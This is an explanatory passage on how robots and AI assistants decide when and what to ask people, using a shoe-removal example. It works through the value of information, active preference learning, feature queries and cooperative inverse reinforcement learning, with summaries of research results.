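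| Noise | 0.2 | −10 | −2 |
| Expected utility | | −3 | −2 |

If the robot doesn't question the host, it asks her to remove them, since −2 is better than −3. If the host first tells the robot the true reason, the robot can let her keep them on when the reason is dirt and ask her to remove them otherwise. The expected value is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, so the question is worth 4 − (−2) = 6. The robot should question the host if the penalty for interrupting is 1, but not if the host is asleep and the penalty for waking them is 8.

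The robot's expected regret if it doesn't ask is also 6 points, because half the time the reason is dirt, and removing the shoes then leaves everyone 12 points worse off than they could have been. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask for clarification and when they act without asking.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question worth asking. Another guest in the same kind of shoes might be equally happy with them on or off. The robot is just as unsure of the reason, but removing the shoes is at least as good as keeping them on whatever the reason is, so the question has no value. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule that an answer has no positive information value if it changes neither the system's beliefs, nor what it has authority to do, nor the value of its later actions. Authority matters because a robot may be sure that the host would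 agree and still need the host's permission.

A system can always ignore an answer, so getting one should never lower its expected utility. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) for questions that change only the system's information. The proof assumes that the system knows how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, including how often people answer incorrectly, which they may well do when asked for a reason.

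Suppose the host names the true reason only 60% of the time and names each of the other two 20% of the time. The robot will hear "dirt" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4. After that answer, the probabilities of dirt, custom and noise are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and letting her keep the shoes on has an expected utility of 3.5. After either of the other answers, removing them is still better, with a utility of −2. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.2, and the question is worth 2.2.

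With the errors split this way, the question is worthless if the host is right less than about 37% of the time, which is barely better than picking one of the three reasons at random. When the host is right 60% of the time, a robot that treated every answer as correct would make the same choices as a more sceptical one. But it would value the question at 6, so it would ask even when asking carried a penalty of 4.

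The calculation also changes if people can correct the robot afterwards. Suppose the robot lets the visitor keep her shoes on, and a host who minds will say so at once. The awkward moment subtracts 3, on top of the 2 subtracted for removing the shoes. Acting first is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5, so asking and getting a true answer adds only 1.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included correction in their method and found that it asked fewer questions when users could correct it. Acting first and relying on correction would be a poor policy with a host too polite to object, or where the first mistake does lasting harm.

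### When a reason is worth more than a verdict

The robot could instead ask for a verdict: "May she keep them on?" For this visitor the verdict is also worth 6, because the robot faces the same choice whether the reason is custom or noise.

A "no" leaves custom at 0.6 and noise at 0.4, so the robot needs a second question if the next visitor arrives in muddy soft-soled shoes. If it had asked for the reason the first time, it could have handled both visitors. A "yes" would also have been enough for both, since it identifies dirt as the reason. Handling the two visitors therefore takes an average of 1.5 verdicts or one why-question, assuming the answers are true and the second visitor's comfort is worth a question.

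So asking why is better if it is less than one and a half times as burdensome as asking for a verdict. If every future guest wears clean hard-soled shoes, the first verdict covers them all and the reason adds nothing. The advantage of asking why depends on future cases varying, so a robot that considers only the current visitor will miss it.

A why-question can also be worth less than asking for a verdict because it is harder to answer correctly. For the visitor with the brace, the host's verdict is worth 4.7 if it is right 90% of the time, whatever the reason, while a stated reason that is right 60% of the time is worth 2.2. The stated reason would have to be right about 86% of the time to be worth as much as the verdict.

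### Learning a reward function from comparisons

With three possible reasons, the robot can work out the value of every answer. Most research on choosing questions deals with a harder case, where the robot must weigh several considerations at once and has to learn how much each matters. In active preference learning, a system chooses which comparisons to show a person and learns a reward function from the answers. The robot might show two ways of carrying a plate and ask which the person prefers.

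Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, set out the usual model. The reward is linear, like the earlier formula for the shoes, with a weight w for each feature φ of an option:

R(option) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights. (Finding out which features belong in the formula takes a different kind of question.) People sometimes pick the option they like less, especially when the two are close, so the model makes their choices noisy:

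P(picks A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Researchers often call this the Bradley-Terry model. The person's chance of picking each option depends only on the difference in reward. If the two options have equal reward, the person picks each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95% of the time. After each answer, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the possible sets of weights.

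The robot might ask the host to choose between clean hard-soled shoes and muddy soft-soled ones. Wearing either pair disrespects the custom equally, so the custom term cancels, and the difference in reward is the weight on dirt minus the weight on noise (counting each feature as 0 or 1). The host's choice is therefore evidence about the weights on dirt and noise but not the weight on custom, however often the robot repeats the question.

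### Volume removal

Finding the best sequence of comparisons takes too much computation, so robots normally choose one question at a time. One popular method was volume removal. After an answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each possible set of weights by the likelihood of that answer given those weights. The probabilities then add up to less than one until the robot rescales them. Volume removal picks the comparison with the largest expected drop in this total, which is the average of 1 − P(answer given the weights).

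*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that volume removal has an absurd best solution: offering the person two identical options. Each answer then has a probability of one half under any weights, so the total probability across the weights falls by half, and no comparison of two options can do better. But every set of weights loses the same proportion, so rescaling restores the robot's earlier beliefs exactly. In the same way, watching more ordinary visits failed to identify the reason for removing shoes. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on other solutions.

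Even when the options differ, they can be too similar to tell apart. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Using volume removal, the robot would split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart well enough to give one.

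### Why information gain favours easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by information gain, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty once a person answers. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H, which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty:

information gain = H(weights) − average of H(weights after the answer).

The same quantity can be written in terms of the answers:

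information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer given the weights).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights exactly, so it measures how unsure the person would be about the answer. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

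With two identical options, the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the plausible weights clearly favour A and the other half B, the robot's uncertainty is still 1 bit but the person's is close to zero, so the gain is nearly 1 bit. The maximum gain is about 0.16 bits if people would choose their preferred option 73% of the time, and about 0.71 bits if they would choose it 95% of the time. The formula therefore gives easy questions higher scores without a separate term for ease, because hesitant answers contain less information.

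Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. For each task, they drew 100 sets of weights at random to represent different users. The robot learned the weights faster with information gain in all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Users also gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. But these simulated users followed the same noisy-choice model that the robot assumed, so the simulations could not show whether real people would find the questions easy.

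A user study tested that with fifteen people on the driving and tossing tasks and twelve on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, mixed together and without knowing which method had chosen each one. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart. After those two tasks, participants watched the behaviour each method had learned and preferred the one learned through information gain.

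The participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand to help them answer consistently, which a host at the door would not have done. The study is still good evidence that a robot should consider how well people can answer its questions. It tests only two ways of choosing comparisons, so it doesn't show whether comparisons are better than other kinds of question.

Information gain is not always the best rule either. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used neural networks instead of a linear reward and trained several on the same answers. A simpler rule, which picks the comparison on which the networks disagree most, outperformed information gain. This may be because a handful of networks gives only a rough estimate of the uncertainty that the information-gain formula needs.

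The method also works better when the robot starts with some information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that, under their model, a robot learns at least as much from demonstrations followed by questions as from the reverse order. In simulations that used volume removal, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. They also cite later research on a drawback of easy questions, which may lead people to underestimate how much the robot has understood.

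### When to stop asking

A robot that only maximizes information gain will keep asking for as long as it is uncertain, even after the next answer is no longer worth the trouble. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that each comparison of two options yields at most 1 bit, and that the yield tends to fall as learning proceeds.

*Asking Easy Questions* scores each question by its information gain minus a penalty, such as one for the time it takes to answer. The robot asks the question with the highest score and stops when even that score is below zero. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the right moment to stop. Because answers partly repeat one another, a series of questions can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if asked first. So if every question's penalty outweighs its information gain, the total penalty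 for any series of questions also outweighs the information it would yield.

The proof assumes that the series of questions is fixed in advance. If the robot can choose its second question based on the first answer, the rule may stop too early, because a poor first question sometimes leads to a very good second one. The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing one question at a time by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence. The 2020 journal version drops this guarantee because information gain lacks a mathematical property that the guarantee requires when each question depends on earlier answers.

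In simulations, the rule stopped close to the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest. But Bıyık and colleagues had first tuned the cost on another 100 simulated users so that it would match the gain at about the time learning levelled off. They needed some such adjustment because information gain is measured in bits, and the method doesn't determine how many bits a minute of the host's evening is worth. With the value of information, the benefit and the cost are both in units of utility, so the robot can compare them directly.

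Whether a question is worth asking may also depend on what else the person could be doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, where a question about one task uses up help that another might need. An agent can sometimes look for the missing information itself, or do other work while it waits for a reply.

### Information that changes no decision

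Information gain counts all uncertainty about the weights, or the reasons, equally, while the value of information counts only uncertainty that affects what the system does. The table compares four questions the robot could ask when the visitor with the brace arrives, assuming the answers are true.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value for this visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Why do people take their shoes off here? | 1.49 | 6 |
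| May she keep them on? | 1.00 | 6 |
| Are muddy soft-soled shoes allowed indoors? | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| After a "no" to the second question: is it custom or noise? | 0.97 | 0 |

The last question would yield almost a full bit of information, but she will have to remove her shoes whatever the answer. A robot that maximized information gain would ask it anyway. It would also prefer asking why to asking for the verdict. That preference could prove useful if later visitors wear other kinds of shoes, but the formula ignores who is likely to visit, so the robot would rank the why-question just as highly if no other guests were coming.

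*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in learning reward functions. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so questions that distinguish between them are wasted. Some weights matter only in a few rare situations, but a robot that chooses questions by information gain tries as hard to learn them as the rest. It also doesn't account for differences between the setting where it learns and the one where it will work.

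One proposed rule first defines what it means for two reward functions to agree, for example that they rank the same set of options in a similar way. The robot then chooses the question whose answer should leave the remaining plausible reward functions in closest agreement. The set of options can come from the place where the robot will be used, so the questions focus on what matters there.

Ellis and colleagues tested this on three problems where the setting changed. In one, a robot learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient, using one model of arm, and then had to apply what it had learned to another. In another, a system learned what makes a good comment from a Reddit forum about veterinary questions and then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum. In all three, systems learned more from the same number of questions when they chose them by the new rule than by information gain.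 The answers came from simulated users, but the results support the idea that a system should choose its questions with future cases in mind.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared information gain with the value of information more directly, in assistants built on language models. Their method, REVOIR, has a model list several things the user might mean and score how plausible each is. The model then writes candidate questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much each answer would improve its final response. A second version differs only in choosing questions to reduce uncertainty.

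On a set of ambiguous factual questions, with a small Llama model, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after asking an average of 5.6 questions. The version that used information gain asked up to 9 and never scored above 0.54, so REVOIR's main advantage over it was asking fewer questions. A much simpler method, which takes a majority vote among 20 attempts by the model, scored 0.56 with about as many questions but needed more computation.

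The results were clearer on a simulated household task, in which an assistant prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, almost the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked roughly one-eleventh as many questions. Language models simulated the users in both tests, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say trials with real people are an important next step.

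### When the estimates are wrong

A common alternative is to ask until the system's confidence passes a fixed threshold, but this ignores what is at stake. The robot is equally unsure about the visitor with the brace and the guest who doesn't mind removing their shoes, but only the first case is worth a question. Dong and colleagues compared thresholds with the value of information on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Without any tuning, the value of information matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

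The method scored worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In a test that combined guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked questions would have scored 0. A system with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so this one must have overestimated the value of some of its questions. It relied on a language model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable for diagnosing diseases than for guessing animals.

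Looking only one question ahead can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose that letting the visitor keep her shoes on is worth −40 if the reason is either custom or noise. The question "Is it custom?" is then worth nothing, because even after a "no" the risk of disturbing the neighbour still makes removing the shoes the better choice. "Is it noise?" is worth nothing either, because the risk of giving offence remains. Together, the two questions are worth 6. A robot that valued them one at a time would ask neither, although it would still value the why-question at 6. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

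All these calculations also depend on which possible reasons the system has considered. If a child's allergy is the real reason for the norm and the robot has never considered it, the robot can't include the chance of discovering the allergy when it estimates the value of asking why. REVOIR can add new interpretations after it hears an answer, but when it decides whether to ask, it simulates answers only from the interpretations it already has. A robot could set aside some probability for "another reason", but it would then have to guess how much a reason it hasn't thought of would change what it should do.

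## Asking which features matter and learning from the answer

Suppose a host tells a robot that they would rather have clean hard-soled shoes indoors than muddy soft-soled ones "because they're clean". Besides stating a preference, the host has given part of a reason by naming a feature that mattered, but they haven't explained what is wrong with dirt or what else might have counted. An open-ended answer to "why?" could contain more, but a named feature is easier to express mathematically because the robot's reward function already has a weight for it.

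Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tried this with self-driving cars. A person watched two ways of driving through the same scene, chose one, and then picked the feature most responsible for the choice from a list of seven, including speed and distance to other cars. The model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

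P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(r × w_f × |difference in feature f|),

where w_f is the weight on the feature and r measures how reliably people identify it. If the two drives differ greatly in speed but only slightly in distance to other cars, and the person still names distance, the weight on distance is probably large. The choice alone would not have shown that.

Ten students answered 20 questions with an added question about features and 20 without one. When they later compared the driving the car had learned from each set, they chose the version with feature questions 74% of the time.

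### Learning from what people leave out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses the features a person doesn't mention. The name refers to pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words literally mean. Someone who explains a choice by saying the shoes were clean suggests that the soles didn't affect it.

The method treats the reward as a sum of separate scores, one for each feature. People compare whole options, and they also compare single features, such as the colours of two mushrooms. The system then adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its predictions move away from people's answers:

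example loss = −log P(the person's choice between the options)

feature loss = −Σ log P(the person's choice on each feature)

joint loss = (1 − m) × example loss + m × feature loss.

Both probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, and m, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A value of 0.5 worked best.

In the earlier formula for the shoes, a was the weight on dirt and c the weight on noise. The host's choice of the clean hard-soled pair depends on a − c, so either a large a or a small c could explain it. The host's separate answer that clean shoes are better than muddy ones depends only on a, so it raises the robot's estimate of a without changing its estimate of c.

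The other part of the method, pragmatic augmentation, creates new examples. The host said nothing about soles, so the system swaps the soles between the two pairs and keeps the host's choice.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The host's answer | Clean, hard-soled | Muddy, soft-soled |
| The created pair | Clean, soft-soled | Muddy, hard-soled |

The host never saw the created pair, whose two options differ in reward by a + c. With a held at 1, the example loss for three values of c is as follows.

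| Weight on noise (c) | Loss from the host's answer alone | Loss with the created pair added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

With the host's answer alone, the loss keeps falling as c falls, so the robot starts to conclude that the host enjoys noise. Adding the created pair makes zero the best value for c. If two options differ in n unmentioned features, the system can swap those features in different combinations to create up to 2ⁿ − 1 new pairs from one answer, or up to 31 when n is five.

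But the host may have mentioned dirt because it settled the matter, and may also mind noise a little. Such a host would agree with the label on the created pair, since clean soft-soled shoes are better on both counts. The loss is still lowest when c is zero, so the robot wrongly learns not to care which of two clean pairs of shoes a visitor wears.

Peng and colleagues augment the data cautiously, swapping only values that the two options already have. They assume an unmentioned feature is irrelevant to that particular choice, but not necessarily to others. A linear reward can't fully capture this distinction because it gives each feature the same weight in every choice.

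Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, compared two ways for a robot to treat what an instruction doesn't mention. A language model read an instruction to a robot arm, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and marked which measurements of the scene were relevant. One version of the system deleted the unmarked measurements. Another kept them but added a penalty whenever changing one altered the reward. Both worked well when the marks were perfect. When the language model made mistakes, the version with the penalty still learned well, but deletion did poorly, probably because the robot could never recover a measurement that the model had wrongly left out. So a robot does better to treat an omission from the instruction as evidence of irrelevance that later observations can outweigh.

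### Mushrooms and flights

Peng and colleagues first tested their method on a mushroom-foraging game. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour, smell and weight, each with three possible values. Simulated users followed hidden reward functions in which one, three or all six features mattered, and they answered every question perfectly. The full method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than plain comparisons did. Feature comparisons and augmentation each helped separately, and combining them worked best.

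The gains were larger when fewer features mattered. That fits how swapping works, since up to five of the six features can be swapped when a user cares about only one, and none can when the user cares about all six. Peng and colleagues expect most real preferences to depend on only a few features. The method will help less in any domain where they are wrong.

The flight-booking task used descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study, some of them untidy, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". For each description, GPT-4 listed which of eight features, including price, airline and arrival time, mattered. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than comparisons alone.

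In one study, 36 people each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. Twelve only chose between mushrooms, twelve also compared them feature by feature, and twelve also described the important features in words. The last group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered.

The people who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only chose, and they were more frustrated and took longer. The people who gave descriptions did not differ significantly from the choice-only group on any of these measures. With twelve people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests that people would rather say what mattered than go through a list.

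The study leaves open whether people can report their own reasons. The researchers gave participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so they only had to report which features appeared in a rule in front of them. A host, by contrast, has to work out the reasons for a habit.

### Working out what a teacher neglected

A robot can also use its earlier lessons to decide which features to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who guides a robot arm several times to show it how to carry a mug across a table. The mug stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the mug level to think about it.

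In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends on each feature's weight multiplied by the attention the teacher pays to that feature. If the attention is close to zero, every possible weight fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot has to ask to find out whether the teacher doesn't care about the feature or just wasn't paying attention to it.

The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with demonstrations from simulated teachers who either attend to the feature or ignore it, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model removes any that are unlikely to matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

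Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Their new demonstrations improved the reward function when the robot named the neglected feature, but not when it gave no guidance or only showed its own attempt. The improvement depended on adjusting the learning method to assume people had attended to the named feature. Without the adjustment, the same demonstrations made the reward function slightly worse.

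Participants also became less consistent about other features. When the robot asked them to focus on its distance from a person, its distance from the laptop varied about three times as much between participants as it did under the other kinds of request. Some participants took the request to mean that they should show the robot a comfortable working distance, while others moved it as far from the person as they could.

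This diagnosis would not have helped with the shoes at the door, because it can detect features that a teacher neglected but not features that always change together. On ordinary visits, dirt, disrespect and noise are all consistently low, so the robot would conclude that the household had attended carefully to all three and ask about none of them.

### Questions about the neglected features

Asking for another demonstration relies on someone who has already struggled to give one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead had the robot show people pairs of movements to choose between. Before the first question, the robot uses its diagnosis to revise its prior (its starting beliefs about the weights). The prior is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, with high precision where the robot is confident and zero precision where it has no information.

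| Feature | Example | Average weight in the prior | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to laptop | Taken from the demonstrations | Taken from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Distance to person | 0 | 0, so the prior favours no weight |
| Irrelevant | Distance to apple | 0 | Higher when a language model is more confident that the feature is irrelevant |

The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so it tends to pick movements that differ in those features, without a separate rule for doing so.

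It can also tell people what it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that when they compare. Their answers then need a different interpretation, so the choice model gives each feature an attention value β:

P(picks A over B) = exp(Σ β_f w_f φ_f(A)) / (exp(Σ β_f w_f φ_f(A)) + exp(Σ β_f w_f φ_f(B))).

Here φ_f is the value of feature f for a movement. Without guidance, β has the same positive value for every feature. With guidance, β keeps that value for the neglected features and is zero for the rest.

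Suppose distance to the person and distance to the laptop both have a weight of 0.5, and β is 1 for any feature the respondent considers. Movement A scores 2 points higher than B on distance to the person and 3 points lower on distance to the laptop. A respondent who considers both features will pick A with probability of about 0.38, and one who considers only distance to the person will pick it with probability of about 0.73. If the robot asked the respondent to consider only distance to the person but interpreted the answer as an overall judgement, it would learn the wrong weights.

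Merker and colleagues simulated 20 situations in which a teacher had neglected one or two features while showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup or a sharp utensil. With the revised prior and no guidance about attention, the robot learned a reward function that scored 13.0% better than one from standard active preference learning after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

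Much of the gain seems to have come from discarding wrong inferences from the demonstrations about neglected features. A version that only reduced the weights of irrelevant features improved less. But if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good information and starts from a worse position.

### When attention narrows too far

Asking people to focus on the neglected features sometimes hurt the robot's performance in these simulations. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. With two, it was roughly the same as with unguided questions. When the robot used the standard prior instead, its performance with guidance leveled off below what it reached without guidance, whether the teacher had neglected one feature or two.

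This happens because a narrow answer contains no information about trade-offs. Suppose distance to the person and distance to the laptop should each have a weight of 0.6. Answers about the person alone keep confirming that more distance is better, and as the robot becomes more certain of this, it might raise its estimate of that weight to 0.9. In the model, the squares of all the weights can add up to no more than 1, so the laptop's weight can then be at most about 0.44. The robot now treats the person as at least twice as important as the laptop, although nobody compared the two.

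A host who considers only noise will likewise pick the softer soles every time. The robot will learn that quiet shoes are good, but not how much mud the host would accept in exchange for quiet. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should broaden people's attention again as it resolves each feature, but they leave the method to later work.

They also tested the approach on 12 people, who answered ten questions in each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the revised prior and with and without guidance. Each addition improved the reward functions, and the two together worked best. With guidance, people found the questions easier and understood their purpose better. They also rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with about 25 without guidance.

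Guidance therefore helped people even with the standard prior, where it had held back the simulated users. This may be because real people who focus on one feature still give some weight to the others, whereas the simulated users ignored them completely. Ten questions may also be too few for the decline to appear. The study's conditions favored guidance, because the robot always received the correct diagnosis and the researchers had told participants which four features mattered.

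Participants did not significantly prefer having guidance. One was not "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", and another liked balancing the features without help. Both comments fit the problem in the simulations, since these participants wanted to express a trade-off that the question required them to ignore.

### Features that matter only in some situations

Both systems add up the contributions of separate features. But if the neighbour minds hard soles only when at home, no fixed weight on noise will be right. A weight low enough to permit heavy footsteps in an empty building would also permit them while the neighbour is asleep. The reward function needs a term in which noise counts only if the neighbour is there.

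In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) designed a query for such cases. The robot shows a person two scenes and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as keeping its distance from a stove. If the stove is off in both scenes, the person can answer that they are equal, however close the robot is. From these answers, the robot learns a version of the feature that takes the situation into account, and it can then give that version an ordinary weight. In simulations, once the robot had learned the features, it matched the accuracy of the alternative methods with a tenth as many questions about overall preferences.

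Twelve people used these queries to teach a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person depending on how sharp it was. Six wanted roughly the same thing and the other six described five variations, so a developer could not have written one rule in advance to suit everyone. Participants' ratings of what the robot had learned levelled off between 50 and 100 questions per feature, which is far more than a host would answer about shoes.

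Peng and colleagues acknowledge a more basic exception, in which a preference is not the sum of preferences about individual features. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring separately about colour, size or bounciness. Asking which feature drove that choice could lead them to name one that played no part in it.

### When the reason is not on the list

A feature query lists only features the system already has. If the host is worried about pollen but the list contains only dirt and noise, the host may choose dirt as the closest match, and the robot will then accept freshly brushed shoes that still carry pollen. Basu and colleagues allowed people to answer "I don't know", which improved learning in simulation. But they modeled that answer as meaning that all the listed features contributed about equally, which is different from none of them being the reason.

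A robot can sometimes detect that it is missing a feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) consider a person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop. The robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it too poorly, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature by moving the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, the person starts with the arm above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. A few such movements in different directions give the robot enough data to learn the feature, which it adds to its reward function.

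A language model can also propose missing features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the model compares a person's demonstration with the robot's best attempt, suggests one feature that explains the difference, and writes code to measure it. The robot then learns new weights and repeats the process if its behaviour still doesn't match the demonstration. On a scale from 0 to 1, this method scored 0.90 at keeping a cup away from a laptop when the destination changed, while a language model that wrote the whole reward function without seeing a demonstration scored 0.63. At keeping the cup away from a person, they scored 0.66 and 0.67 respectively. The method works only when the language model's assumptions about what matters agree with the person's. In simulation, the system also used the true features to decide when to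 stop.

Both methods would struggle if the host's reason were respect for a custom. The first needs a physical movement from more of the feature to less, and the code in the second calculates a feature from the positions of the robot and other objects. But wearing the same shoes on the same floor may be disrespectful on one visit and polite on the next, because this time the host has said "please, keep them on". Pragmatic augmentation fails here too, since it can swap the soles of two pairs of shoes, but respect isn't a physical feature of the shoes.

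The robot could add a feature called "disrespect" that equals 1 whenever someone wears shoes indoors. This feature would fit every ordinary visit, but it only restates the norm, so the robot would object to a guest whom the host had invited to keep their shoes on.

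## Questions in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

So far the host has only supplied information, by answering comparison questions, naming features or guiding the robot's arm, while the robot has decided what to ask and what to conclude. But a host also wants the robot to get things right, and may make an extra effort to be understood. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes the person and the robot as players on the same side of a game.

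"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watched someone's morning routine and adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. Making the person's reward the robot's objective from the start easily fixes this. The harder problem is that the method assumes people behave efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, rather than just make a cup as fast as possible. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

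### The game and its hidden parameter

An assistance game, also called a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, has the following parts.

| Part | Meaning | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Who has arrived, and in what shoes |
| A^H and A^R | Actions open to the person and to the robot | The host can speak or stay silent; the robot can admit a guest, ask for their shoes or question the host |
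| T | Probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Who arrives next |
| Θ | Possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is true | Dirt, custom or noise |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward, which both players receive | How well the visit goes for the host |
| P₀ | Starting probabilities, known to both players | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three reasons |
| γ | A discount between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight | How much tomorrow's guests count |

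Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions and receive the same reward, and they try to maximize the discounted total. The person therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although the formula has no term for either. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the robot's environment, so it left out this incentive to teach.

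Games in which partners hold different private information are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because only the person has private information, and that information is just θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see, which excludes θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a plan that covers every possible θ, such as "if the reason is dirt, say so, and otherwise stay silent". The coordinator therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the state. Here the state combines the state of the world with θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| possibilities. To play its part in an optimal solution, the robot needs to track only the current state of the world and its probabilities for θ.

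POMDPs are still difficult to solve. If the host has two possible actions, the coordinator must choose among 8 plans when there are three possible reasons and over a million when there are twenty. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor and still find the best solution.

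### Why the person's best strategy is to teach

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples if θ were below 0.5 and two paperclips if it were above 0.5. They would consider making one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour responds to two staples by making 90 more, and makes 50 of each only after seeing the expert make one of each. If θ were 0.49, for example, the expert would make two staples and the robot would make 90 more.

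| The person makes | Reward from those items | The robot then makes | Reward from those items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 by making one of each and gains 4.1 in return. By the same calculation, making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. So expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects it.

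Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then inferred a reward function, started again from a random square and acted alone. The "expert" version of the person drove straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The "instructive" version chose its path by a rule that traded reward along the way against how well the path represented the person's preferences as a whole:

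score = reward along the path − η × (distance between the path's features and the features a robot with the true θ would be expected to encounter)².

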